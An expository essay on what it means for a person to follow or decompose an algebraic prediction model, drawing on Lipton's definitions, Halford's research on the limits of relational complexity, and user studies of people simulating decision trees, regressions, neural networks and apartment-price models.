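# How much of an algebraic model a person can follow, and when a term keeps its meaning inside a larger model

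## What it means to understand an algebraic model

An algebraic model is a formula that turns input values into a prediction. A lender may use one to calculate a credit score from a customer's debts and late payments, and an astronomer may use one to calculate the gravitational pull between two objects from their masses and the distance between them. Some of these formulas fit on one line, while others contain billions of fixed numbers. People who depend on the predictions often want to understand the formula so that they can catch its mistakes or decide how far to trust it. Computer scientists call a formula that people can understand interpretable, but for years they used the word without agreeing on what it meant. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sorted out the meanings then in use. Two of them, simulatability and decomposability, concern the formula itself. Researchers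 still use both, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) used them to classify the models in a benchmark.

### The parts of a formula

A small invented model of house prices is enough to show the vocabulary. Area is in square metres and the price is in thousands:

predicted price = 100 + 2 × area + 30 × bathrooms

The terms are the parts that are added together: 100, 2 × area and 30 × bathrooms. Area and bathrooms are the input variables, which statisticians call covariates. The fixed number that multiplies a covariate is its coefficient, which is 2 for area and 30 for bathrooms. The 100 multiplies no covariate and is called a constant. In practice a computer chooses all three numbers so that the predictions are close to recorded sale prices, and numbers chosen this way are called the model's parameters. For a house of 80 square metres with two bathrooms, the terms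 are 100, 160 and 60, so the predicted price is 320.

An operation is one step of calculation, such as an addition, a multiplication, a comparison or taking a sine. The price model needs two multiplications and two additions, four operations in total. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) also counts variables and constants when measuring a formula's size, which gives the price model a size of nine.

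Any such count depends on which operations are allowed as single steps. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, showed that the single operation eˣ − ln(y), together with the number 1, can reproduce every function on a scientific calculator. The shortest version of multiplication he found in that notation takes 17 symbols, but this doesn't make multiplication any harder for a person. A count of operations is therefore informative only when the reader already knows how to carry out those operations.

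### Running the whole and reading the parts

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but expects the limits of human thought to keep the disagreement within several factors of ten. His definition does not specify whether the person may use paper or a calculator. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) is stricter, requiring that the person be able to simulate the model in their head and reason about its whole decision process.

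It is also unclear whether to count the whole model or only the part used for a single prediction. *Interpretable machine learning* reproduces a list of seven if-then rules for stroke risk. A reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits, so for a patient over 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body), one rule is enough. Lipton noticed the same thing in decision trees, which can be enormous even though each prediction follows a single short path. He suggested that simulatability might have two versions, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. The difference hardly matters for a plain sum, because every prediction uses every term.

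A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The price model meets this condition. A buyer can see the floor area and count the bathrooms, the 2 is the price in thousands per extra square metre, and the partial result of 160 is the part of the predicted price associated with floor space. Lipton points out that the inputs have to make sense too. If someone replaces area with an anonymous column labelled V17, the arithmetic is just as easy, but nobody can tell what the 2 measures.

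A model can also lose simulatability and keep its decomposability. Suppose an agency keeps adding covariates, such as the age of the roof or the distance to a station, until the formula has a constant and 200 terms of the form coefficient × covariate. One prediction now takes 200 multiplications and 200 additions. Nobody does that in their head, and with a calculator it takes more than half an hour at five seconds a step. Yet anyone can still read a term such as −4 × kilometres to the station. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They require that each concept have the same meaning in the model as it has for the user, and separately that the model combine concepts only in ways the user can reason through. Their example is a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and", which no human can process even if every condition is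 clear.

Reading the parts of a model is useful even when the model is too big for a person to run. *Interpretable machine learning* describes a model of the risk of death from pneumonia, which researchers fitted to the records of 14,199 patients with 46 features each. The model adds up a curve for each feature and a term for each of some pairs of features. By looking at the parts one at a time, without working through a full prediction, the researchers found that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk. Asthma raises the risk, but the patients with asthma had received aggressive care, and fewer of them had died. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit would have given these patients low priority.

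The opposite case is a formula that anyone can run and nobody can read in pieces. Odrzywołek gives a good one:

1 / (1 / (1/x + 1) − 1) + 1

Six steps on a calculator change the sign of x: take the reciprocal, add 1, take the reciprocal, subtract 1, take the reciprocal again, and add 1. Starting from x = 4, the display shows 0.25, 1.25, 0.8, −0.2, −5 and finally −4. If x is an area in square metres, the second step adds the plain number 1 to a quantity measured per square metre, so neither the result nor anything calculated from it has a sensible description. If x instead stands for odds of 4 to 1 in favour of something, the 0.8 is the matching probability. But that explanation depends on x being odds, so it doesn't help someone working with areas.

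Even a short formula may be impossible to run by hand. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, presents one with seven operations and a single parameter α:

sin²(2^(xτ) × arcsin √α)

Here x is the position of a value in a list and τ sets the precision. With the right α, the formula reproduces any list of values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, including a drawing or a voice recording, because the digits of α store the data. In the construction behind the formula, storing 1,000 values at 8 bits of precision each takes about 2,400 decimal digits, more than any pocket calculator can hold. α has no meaning comparable to a price per bathroom, and the low count of operations doesn't reflect the complexity in its digits.

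The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as also decomposable. This is defensible if simulating a model means thinking it through as a whole, since a person who does that presumably understands the pieces. Lipton's definition requires only that a person can carry out the steps, so the sign-changing formula is simulatable even though its parts are not meaningful. The disagreement is over the definition of simulatability, and Lipton's has the advantage of separating the ability to do the arithmetic from an understanding of what the terms mean.

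*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) uses "decomposability" more loosely, to mean writing a model's output as a sum or composition of contributions from the inputs or their combinations, and warns that this is not quite the same as interpretability. A sum over 200 anonymous columns would be decomposable in this sense but would fail Lipton's test. Billa et al. ask instead that a person be able to analyse each component independently of the others. This adds to Lipton's test, because a part may have an intuitive explanation that holds only as long as the rest of the formula stays fixed.

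### When one part depends on another

One extra term in the price model is enough to show the problem:

predicted price = 100 + 2 × area + 30 × bathrooms + 0.5 × area × bathrooms

The number of operations rises only from four to seven, but the meaning of the model changes more. An additional bathroom now adds 30 + 0.5 × area to the predicted price, which is 50 in a flat of 40 square metres and 70 in one of 80. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one covariate depends on the value of another. The 30 is still in the formula, but it is now the amount a bathroom adds to the predicted price of a house with no floor area. A model without interactions, in which each function in the sum takes only one covariate, is called an additive model. The original price model is additive, and it would still be additive if a curve replaced the straight-line term for area.

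Parts of a model can be readable even when its variables interact. Newton's law of gravity multiplies two masses and divides by the square of the distance, so the effect of each quantity depends on the others. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, observe that the law's constant still has a plain meaning, the strength of gravity, because the force is directly proportional to it. They add that a physicist can predict closed orbits from the form of the law, without knowing the constant's value or looking at any data. This is a useful kind of understanding that doesn't require stepping through a calculation.

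Neural networks are harder. A neural network is a formula made of layers of weighted sums, in which each sum passes through a simple function such as max(0, z). This function leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. The sums between the inputs and the final output, each with its function, are the hidden units. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, write the general unit as σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the w's are coefficients, usually called weights, b is a constant and σ is the simple function. With the two covariates of the price model, one hidden unit might be

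h = max(0, 0.5 × area − 12 × bathrooms − 4)

For 80 square metres and two bathrooms, the sum is 40 − 24 − 4, so h is 12. Computing h takes two multiplications, two subtractions and one comparison with zero. A layer consists of many such units, all with the same inputs but each with its own weights. Any further layer takes the values of these units as its inputs, and a final weighted sum produces the prediction. A network with a single layer of 100 hidden units needs 700 operations, all of them easy, with 500 for the units and 200 for adding up their weighted values and a constant.

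The unit above contains an interaction between area and bathrooms, although it never multiplies them. At 80 square metres, a third bathroom lowers h from 12 to 0. At 40 square metres, h is already 0 with two bathrooms, and a third changes nothing. The kink in max(0, z) causes this interaction. Changing one covariate has no effect on h while z stays below zero, and the value at which z crosses zero depends on the other covariate.

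The computer chose the weights to make the final prediction accurate, and nothing in that procedure ties h to bathrooms and halls as a builder would think of them. One could invent an interpretation of h, such as half of the floor space that remains after setting aside 24 square metres for each bathroom and 8 for a hall. Units in a second layer would be harder to interpret, because each is a weighted sum of quantities whose own interpretations are doubtful. Tull and colleagues conclude that a network's inputs and outputs typically have an interpretation, but its internal variables typically do not.

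### Two questions that need separate answers

How many terms, operations and interacting variables can a person follow in a formula? When can a person understand one part of it without understanding the rest?

How much of a model a person can follow depends on their practice, the time available and whether they have a calculator, so psychologists have to measure the limits. The type of model alone does not determine how easy it is to follow, because a compact network can be easier to step through than a linear model with hundreds of covariates, as Lipton pointed out. Whether a part can be understood alone depends on the algebra, on what the inputs stand for and on how they vary together in the data. Once the formula includes area × bathrooms, the 30 no longer has its old meaning, however good the reader's memory is. Being able to read every term does little to help a seller check a prediction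 built from 200 of them, because the seller has to compute the whole sum.

Improving a model in one respect can damage it in the other. Cutting 200 terms down to ten produces a formula that people can work through, but it may change what the ten remaining coefficients measure. Replacing the area × bathrooms term with separate bathroom prices for small, medium and large houses lets people understand each price by itself, but it makes the formula longer.

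## How many interacting variables a person can think about at once

Psychologists distinguish between storage, which is holding information in mind, and processing, which is reasoning with it. Adding 79 and 86 without paper takes both. Working out that 9 and 6 make 15 is processing, because the person has to consider the two numbers together. Remembering the 5 and the carried 1 while adding 7 and 8 is storage. Storage and processing have separate limits, and a formula can exceed either.

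### Storing items and relating variables

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can handle about seven chunks at a time. A chunk is anything a person treats as a single unit, so a digit, a letter and a word each count as one, although a word carries much more information than a letter. Later estimates were lower. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) reviewed several of them in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*. Donald Broadbent found that people recall items from memory in groups of about three, and suggested that Miller's seven might come from two systems that each hold three or four items. In a study of how people scan a display, participants most often took in four items at once, with a range from three to five. Nelson Cowan reviewed the evidence on storage in 2001 and also estimated about four.

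Halford and colleagues' own proposal is about processing. They argue that reasoning becomes hard when a person has to relate many variables in a single step, and they call the number of those variables relational complexity. "Fido is a dog" has one slot that can vary, so it is a unary relation. "A whale is bigger than a dolphin" has two and is binary. Addition is ternary because it relates two numbers to their sum, and any two of the three determine the third. A proportion, a/b = c/d, is quaternary, and any three of its numbers determine the fourth. The prediction counts as a variable in a model, just as the sum does in addition, so two interacting covariates and the prediction form a ternary relation.

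Their everyday example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money a person has, the relation is binary. It becomes ternary if the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more to someone with plenty of money than to someone with little. It becomes quaternary if hunger also leads people to overspend, unless they are very poor.

Halford and colleagues rate a task's complexity by its hardest step, assuming that people use the least demanding method available to them. Counting the peas in a box may take hundreds of steps, but it is a simple task because each step involves only the next pea and the count so far. Their example of a short but very complex task is understanding the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." Every word is familiar and the whole sentence is in front of the reader, so storage can't be the only difficulty. The reader also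 has to decide who slept, who met whom and who saw whom, and cannot settle any of these without the others.

The number of variables in a description also doesn't settle its complexity, because people can sometimes split the description into simpler parts. Suppose that John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. Each fact involves a person, a game and a place, but two lists preserve all the information: who played which game, and where each game took place. Now add that Mark also played soccer at the school. The two lists would then imply that John played soccer at the school, which is false. The other two ways of splitting the facts also imply something false. To keep track of the four facts correctly, a person has to consider person, game and place together.

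### The experiment with interactions

Statistical interactions can't be split into parts and considered separately either, so Halford and his co-workers used them to look for the limit. In a bar graph of house prices, for example, there is a two-way interaction between bathrooms and size if a second bathroom raises the price more in large houses than in small ones. If that difference is greater for new houses than for old ones, the interaction is three-way. If the effect of age on that difference varies between the city and the country, it is four-way. Someone who looked only at bathrooms and size would be averaging over old and new houses, and might describe neither correctly.

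Halford and colleagues report an early attempt to measure this limit, in which thirty academics and graduate students, all with experience of interactions, named the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. Nobody checked whether those six could interpret a four-way interaction, so the answers measure confidence more than ability.

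Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested performance directly by asking participants to correctly complete descriptions of interactions shown in bar graphs. The participants were thirty academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell. One participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

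Chance performance is stronger evidence of a limit than slower answers, because it means that the participants got nothing useful out of graphs that contained the answer. Slower answers alone would be weak evidence, because graphs of larger interactions take more reading. If each variable has two values, a three-way interaction needs eight bars, a four-way interaction 16 and a five-way interaction 32. Some of the difficulty may also have come from the descriptions, since the task involved fitting words to graphs.

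Thirty academics are too few and too unusual to show how the limit varies in the population, but they are more useful as a guide to its upper end. Academics probably read more graphs than most people, so most other readers probably can't solve a problem that academics can't. Someone with long practice at five-way interactions might still learn to recognise common patterns in them.

The two papers count variables differently. In 1998 Halford and colleagues included the outcome, so a three-way interaction related four variables, the most they thought people could manage. In 2005 Halford, Baker and colleagues left the outcome out, so a four-way interaction related four variables rather than the five it would have under the earlier count. The evidence puts the limit for someone reading a formula at three or four interacting covariates. In the 1998 paper, Halford and colleagues called the limit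 soft, meaning that people differ and that performance declines gradually.

Graeme Halford told his university's news service that people would be unable to understand a world with five dimensions. This much broader conclusion goes too far, because mathematicians routinely calculate distances in five dimensions. They square five differences one at a time, add the squares and take the square root. They don't have to picture the five dimensions together, and the theory itself explains why such a method works.

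### Ways round the limit

Halford and colleagues use the term "segmentation" for breaking a task into steps, none of which relates too many variables to think about at once, and doing the steps in order. For example, checking whether 4/8 equals 12/24 seems to require relating four numbers at once, but a person can divide 4 by 8 to get 0.5, divide 12 by 24 to get 0.5, and compare the results. Each division relates only three numbers.

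To solve a problem in steps, someone first has to find the steps. This usually requires understanding the whole structure, which is what the person was trying to avoid. The person also has to store each partial result until a later step uses it. A schoolchild can compare two fractions by a method the teacher supplied without knowing why it works, but won't know what to do if the problem appears in a form the method doesn't cover.

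The other way to get around the limit is chunking, which means treating several related variables as one. Speed is distance divided by time, so it relates three variables, but a driver reads it from a dial as a single number. Change in speed divided by time then gives acceleration, and acceleration multiplied by mass gives force. A student who learns these concepts one after another can reason about force without relating more than four variables at once.

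Chunking hides how the variables inside a chunk are related. A dial that reads 60 kilometres per hour doesn't show how the speed would change if the distance were longer and the time shorter. To work that out, the driver has to think about speed, distance and time separately. Chunks also take time to learn, and people learn them only when the same parts keep occurring together.

Someone who can't split the task or chunk it may simplify it without noticing. Halford and colleagues compare this to a researcher who analyses a three-factor experiment two factors at a time. Most of the conclusions will be right, but the researcher will miss any three-way interaction. Halford told the University of Queensland that this is a serious risk for people who coordinate fire-fighting, because they work under time pressure and may meet unusual combinations of circumstances. The same could happen to a reader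 who checks a formula only on typical cases, because a simplified version of the formula would pass every check but be wrong for an unusual house.

### Objections to the theory

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 1998 paper with commentaries. John Sweller, who studies how people learn to solve problems, thought the measure promising but doubted that anyone could apply it without knowing what a particular person had already chunked. A beginner who has to look up what distance, rate and time mean is dealing with more than three variables, while an expert is dealing with fewer than three. He also noted that some versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, are 16 times as hard as others with the same logical structure, depending on the accompanying story.

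Sweller compared a calendar puzzle with an equivalent one about numbers. If Friday comes five days after the day before yesterday, which day is tomorrow? Most people find this surprisingly hard. If the days are numbered from Sunday as 1 and x is tomorrow, the same problem becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which is easy to solve and gives 4, or Wednesday. Halford and his co-authors reply in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes* that two problems with the same structure can differ in complexity. Anyone who has learned algebra already knows how to split the equation into small subtractions, but the hard part of the calendar puzzle is working out such a method.

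The appeal to chunking and segmentation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Juan Pascual-Leone objected that the two serve as loopholes. On his reading of the theory's method, the first move in a four-disc Tower of Hanoi has a complexity of ten, well above the supposed limit, yet people solve the puzzle. Defenders of the theory can always say that people must have chunked or split the task. Usha Goswami objected similarly that, in research on children, a child's failure counts as evidence that a relation was too complex, but no independent test shows whether a child who succeeds used a relation of that complexity.

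The authors reply that rules restrict these explanations. A person cannot use the relations inside a chunk while treating it as a unit, and cannot deal with two pieces of information separately when each affects the interpretation of the other. The authors add that researchers need independent evidence of how people perform a task before calculating its complexity. With such evidence, the theory makes predictions that could turn out false. Without it, a supporter can explain every success by chunking and every failure by overload, so Pascual-Leone's objection still applies to any task whose steps nobody has studied. The objection is weaker against the experiment with interactions, where the structure of the problem limits how far anyone can split it.

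Margaret Chalmers and Brendan McGonigle questioned whether people need to consider so much at once. Children of about seven can arrange eight objects by size. If the theory treated this as a relation among eight variables, the task would be too hard for any adult. Halford and his co-authors reply that only the hardest step matters. Someone who knows that A is larger than both B and C needs to know how B compares with C before putting all three in order. That step relates three objects, and the child can place the rest in the same way.

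Evidence from patients with brain damage supports counting the variables in each step. In their commentary on the 1998 paper, James Waltz, Barbara Knowlton and Keith Holyoak describe a test in which people read statements such as "Bob is taller than Fred" and arranged name cards by height. When the statements came in order of height, each new name went at the end of the row. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, scored above 80%, about as well as healthy people. When the statements were scrambled, so that people had to combine two of them to place a name, the same patients did no better than chance. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere still scored above 80%. Both versions had the same number of names and statements, so the number of items to remember cannot explain the difference.

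### Solving equations with digits in mind

Someone who reads a formula without paper has to store partial results while reasoning. Anderson, Reder and Lebiere (1996), in *Working Memory*, measured how much the two interfere. In their first experiment, 15 students and staff at Carnegie Mellon University saw a string of two, four or six digits and then an equation. They solved the equation without paper, typed the answer and then typed the digits from memory. Some equations took one step, such as 3x = 6, and others took two, such as 3x + 2 = 8. In half of the problems, two of the numbers were replaced by the letters a and b, for which people had to substitute the first two digits they were remembering.

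Remembering digits and solving equations each made the other harder. People solved fewer equations correctly when they were holding six digits in memory than when they were holding four, although going from two to four made no significant difference. Solving a two-step equation reduced the share of digit strings they recalled perfectly by 3.7 percentage points. The delay before recall does not explain this drop, because replacing the letters with digits took about as long as an extra step of algebra but had no effect on recall.

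Every equation in the second experiment took one step to solve, but half contained signed fractions instead of whole numbers. The 20 participants took almost five times as long on the equations with fractions, although the rule for moving a number to the other side is the same for 3/4 as for 3. Fractions also require more arithmetic. Holding digits in memory slowed participants more when the equations contained fractions. Each extra digit added 0.33 seconds to the solution time in the easiest condition, which had whole numbers and no letters to replace, and 1.88 seconds when the equations had both fractions and letters.

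To explain these results, Anderson and colleagues assumed that people have a fixed amount of attention and divide it equally among everything they are keeping track of. A two-step equation in their first experiment has seven symbols. With a string of s digits in memory as well, each item receives

1 / (7 + s)

of the total. With two digits that is one ninth, and with six it is one thirteenth. The smaller the share, the more slowly and less reliably a person remembers the facts that the calculation needs, such as 3 + 4 = 7. This assumption fitted the first experiment better than a rival model with separate capacities for the digits and the equation, even though the rival had two more adjustable numbers. In the second experiment, the two models fitted about equally well. So the interference is well established, but its cause is less certain.

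Their model measures the burden of an equation by its number of symbols. Halford and colleagues doubted that this number reflects the difficulty of the reasoning. Both views can be right, but in different situations. When a person works without paper, remembering each symbol takes some attention. Once the equation is on a page, the number of symbols matters less, and the main difficulty is how many of them the reader has to relate in one step.

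### Layout, paper and practice

Paper relieves storage, but it also gives a formula a visual layout, and the layout affects what people think the formula means. In a + b × c + d, the rules of algebra require the reader to multiply b by c before adding anything. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, asked 51 undergraduates whether equations like this one are true for all values of the letters:

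a + b × c + d = c + d × a + b

The two sides are not equivalent. Someone who wrongly added before multiplying would think they were, because both sides would then be (a + b) multiplied by (c + d). This mistake would change the answer for half of the equations in the experiment but not for the rest.

Landy and Goldstone then varied the spacing. Some equations had narrow gaps around the multiplication signs and wide gaps around the plus signs, which matches the correct order of operations. Others had the reverse, so that a + b and c + d looked like units. The instructions reminded everyone of the correct order. The researchers excluded seven people who did poorly even with normal spacing. Among the remaining 44 students, misleading spacing lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 55% when the order of operations mattered. Guessing would have given 50%. When the order did not matter, accuracy differed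 by only 2 points. All but one of the 44 students did worse with misleading spacing on the equations where the order mattered.

These students knew the rule, could look at the equation for as long as they wanted and learned after every answer whether it was right. Odd spacing changed which letters they grouped together. If it had only made the letters harder to read or compare, it would have had more than a small effect on the other equations. Drawing ovals around parts of the equation had a similar effect, and placing similar-looking expressions next to each other had a smaller one. Harrison, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Spacing Out! Manipulating Spatial Features in Mathematical Expressions Affects Performance*, found that spacing also affected ordinary homework. Students whose problems mixed helpful and misleading spacing had to solve more problems to finish the assignment than students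 whose problems all had helpful spacing.

In Halford's terms, good spacing helps the reader with segmentation by marking b × c as something to work out first and then treat as a single number. Bad spacing suggests the wrong steps, and people tend to follow it even when they know the correct order.

Practice also helps by supplying chunks. In another commentary on the 1998 paper, Dedre Gentner and Mary Jo Rattermann describe a game in which a child saw a sticker under one of three objects of different sizes and had to find the sticker under the matching object in a second set. The matching object had the same rank by size, but the second set also included a distracting object that was identical in size to the first one and had a different rank. Three-year-olds got 43% right and five-year-olds 82%. When the experimenters called the objects Daddy, Mommy and Baby, three-year-olds got 84% right.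 Within one session, the names taught them to see the three sizes as a familiar pattern. This counts against a limit fixed by age alone, and it suggests that a physicist and a beginner may face quite different tasks when they read the same formula.

### What a count of terms leaves out

W. Bentley MacLeod, an economist, argued in his commentary that the number of variables alone does not make a problem complex. He imagined a manager deciding how much money to give each of several activities. If the activities are independent, the manager can decide on them one at a time, and twice as many activities take twice as much work. If they share a fixed budget, each amount affects what remains for the others, and the problem is much harder even with the same number of activities. MacLeod meant this as a criticism, but it agrees with the rule that only variables that interact have to be considered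 together.

The same applies to formulas. The house-price model with 200 covariates takes 400 operations, but a person with a calculator who keeps a running total never relates more than three numbers in a step: the total so far, the next term and the new total. Compare a much shorter formula, in which the value of a bathroom depends on the floor area and on the age of the house in years:

predicted price = 100 + 2 × area + 30 × bathrooms + 0.5 × area × bathrooms − 0.01 × area × bathrooms × age

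This model has only five terms and eleven operations, and calculating a price from it is easy. Understanding how the variables together affect the price is harder. In a ten-year-old house, an extra bathroom adds 46 to the predicted price at 40 square metres and 62 at 80 square metres. In a fifty-year-old house, it adds 30 at either size. To see why floor area doesn't change what a bathroom adds in the older house, a reader has to relate four variables (area, bathrooms, age and price), the most that Halford and colleagues expected people to manage in one step.

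Rewriting the last two terms as (0.5 − 0.01 × age) × area × bathrooms makes this easier. The reader can work out the bracket first, which gives 0.4 at ten years and 0 at fifty, and then read the rest as a formula with two interacting covariates. As usual with segmentation, the simpler formula is correct for only one age at a time.

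## Experiments in which people work through a model's arithmetic

Psychologists measured these limits with bar graphs, strings of digits and short equations. Computer scientists have since tested people on complete prediction models. In the most common task, called forward simulation, a person sees the inputs and the model and works out what the model will predict. In counterfactual simulation, the person knows one prediction and works out what happens to it when an input changes. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits this distinction to Hase and Bansal, and notes that controlled studies with people are difficult to scale up.

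### Filling in a worksheet

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online to do both tasks. To show why the tasks matter, they give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a computer. The lawyer may want to check that the score is correct, and to argue about how much it would change if one fact about the client were slightly different.

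Each participant worked with three models in random order: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. A decision tree is a diagram of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an input is below 10, and the reader follows the answers down to a prediction. A logistic regression adds up a constant and terms of the form coefficient × covariate, as the house-price model does, then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. All three models gave a final yes-or-no answer. The researchers analysed the results of 930 people, who said they had made a full effort and who had answered a simple addition problem correctly.

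The covariates had letters for names and artificial values, so nobody could use knowledge of houses or patients to guess the answer. For the logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet. They multiplied each input by its coefficient, added up the results, added the constant and then calculated

1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total))

by typing it into a search engine if they wanted. A result of at least 0.5 meant yes. For the neural network they filled in a similar worksheet for every unit, with one page per layer. One of the networks that Slack and colleagues reproduce has only two inputs, but running it takes 18 multiplications, 18 additions and six comparisons with zero before the final conversion.

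The conversion was unnecessary. Its result is above 0.5 whenever the total is above 0, so anyone who noticed this could have answered from the sign of the total. Participants who followed the worksheet to the end did a step that a person with some training would have skipped.

After each answer, participants got a "what if" question in which one input changed slightly, for example from −85 to −89, and they had to give the model's new answer. They could see their completed worksheet but had no blanks to fill in for the new input. The researchers chose the questions so that either guessing at random or always assuming the answer had stayed the same would get half of them right.

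| Correct answers out of 930 | Running the model | "What if" question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

All of these results were better than chance except the 499 correct "what if" answers for the neural network. But guessing inflates the scores. If everyone who failed to work out an answer picked one at random, only about 54% of participants worked out the tree's prediction, 27% the logistic regression's and 20% the network's. This estimate is rough because someone who makes an arithmetic mistake may do better or worse than someone who guesses. Even so, the scores are low for people who had step-by-step instructions, an available calculator and at most five inputs.

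Running the network was not measurably harder than running the logistic regression, since the gap between 592 and 556 could be due to chance. This fits the idea that people can manage long calculations if each step involves only a few numbers. But some participants took more than 30 minutes over a network. Slack and colleagues suspect that people kept going because they feared losing their pay, in which case a lawyer with other work to do might have stopped.

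The two models differed more clearly on the "what if" questions. In a logistic regression, the total changes by the coefficient multiplied by the change in the input, so a person can find the answer with one multiplication and one addition to the total on the worksheet. In a network, the change passes through every unit that uses the input, and some of those units may stay at zero or become nonzero.

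In the two-input network, lowering the first input from −85 to −89 raises two of the three units in the first layer and leaves the third at zero. The second-layer weights on the two rising values are negative or zero, and all the units in that layer were already at zero, so they stay there and the answer is still no. A participant who noticed this would need hardly any arithmetic, but would have to track the direction of each change through two layers. People spent much less time on the "what if" questions than on the original ones, so most were probably not redoing the whole calculation.

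### Counting a computer's operations

Slack and colleagues also wanted a number that would predict how hard a model of any type is to follow. They tried the runtime operation count, the number of operations a computer carries out to make one prediction. To get it, they rewrote the models in plain Python and had a program count the arithmetic and logical operations as each model ran.

In a decision tree, each question on the path takes a computer three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and making the comparison. In one example tree, an input that reaches its answer after five questions takes 17 operations, and one that goes through ten questions takes 32. The count therefore measures the part of the model used for a single prediction, which is one of the two versions of simulatability that Lipton suggested. It also counts a computer's work, and a person looking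 at a diagram can see where a branch ends without checking at each step.

People spent longer on predictions that took more operations. Their accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose for decision trees, but showed no clear trend within the logistic regressions or within the networks. Slack and colleagues suggest this may be because the operation counts for those two types covered a narrower range, or because some participants never understood the task.

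People consistently failed on the largest networks, and the researchers suggest that people may be unable to follow models with more than 100 operations. The evidence for this threshold is weak because only networks had that many operations. A tree or regression of the same size might have been too big to display. The failures could be due to the number of operations or to something else about networks, such as how a change in one input spreads through the units. A fair test would need a logistic regression with as many operations as the largest network.

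Other research also suggests that extra steps often slow people down. Slack and colleagues describe six experiments by Isaac Lage and others in which a total of 900 participants used sets of logical rules to make predictions. More complicated rules took people longer to use but did not significantly reduce their accuracy.

A model can also far exceed such a threshold and still have terms that are easy to read, as the house-price model with 200 covariates does.

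### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Removing the meaning of the inputs kept prior knowledge out of the results, but it also prevented participants from noticing a ridiculous prediction. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) used real covariates instead. In four experiments, 3,800 people in the United States estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The researchers registered their hypotheses before each experiment, which makes it harder to present a chance result as one they had predicted.

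In the first experiment, 1,250 people looked at apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. All of them saw eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, the number of rooms and the distance to the subway. Some of them had a model that used only two of these facts, and others had a model that used all eight. Within each group, half saw the coefficients and half saw only the predictions. A fifth group had no model. The instructions, which appear in an earlier version of the paper, explained the two-covariate model as

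predicted price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

Participants first studied ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction and the actual price for each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Ten of the twelve were ordinary apartments, and for those ten the average distance between participants' guesses and the model's predictions was as follows.

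| Average error in guessing the prediction | Coefficients visible | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two covariates | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| Eight covariates | $261,000 | $239,000 |

As the researchers expected, people did best with the visible two-covariate model. They did worst with the visible eight-covariate model, worse even than people who saw no coefficients and had to rely on the examples. The researchers had not registered this second comparison in advance, but the pattern appeared again in their second experiment, in which 750 new people saw the same apartments with prices divided by ten. With visible coefficients, the error was $12,000 for the two-covariate model and $26,000 for the eight-covariate model. With hidden coefficients, the errors were $20,000 and $22,000.

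Even the best group's average error, $132,000, was large for such a short formula. The predictions on the screen were rounded to the nearest $100,000, so anyone who did the two multiplications, the addition and the subtraction correctly would have been off by at most $50,000. Many people must have been estimating or making mistakes, and few can have worked the formula out exactly every time, although it was well within their ability.

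Participants had trouble with the eight-covariate model even though, for the ten ordinary apartments the researchers had picked, its predictions rounded to the same figures as the two-covariate model's. Both models had the same constant and the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area. For one apartment, the six additional terms lowered the prediction from $1,015,000 to $957,560, and both figures round to $1 million. Participants could have ignored those six terms and still been right, but to know that, they would have had to calculate the terms or learn from experience how small they usually were.

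People who could predict the model better did not follow it more closely. On average, people's own estimates differed from the model's by $155,000 with the visible two-covariate model and by $151,000 with the hidden eight-covariate model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On ordinary apartments, all the groups with a model made better estimates than the group without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's prediction.

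### When visible coefficients hide a mistake

The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would notice a bad prediction. They invented one of them, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, it gives a price of $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this price than people who could not, although the researchers had expected them to be better at correcting it. The same thing happened in the second experiment.

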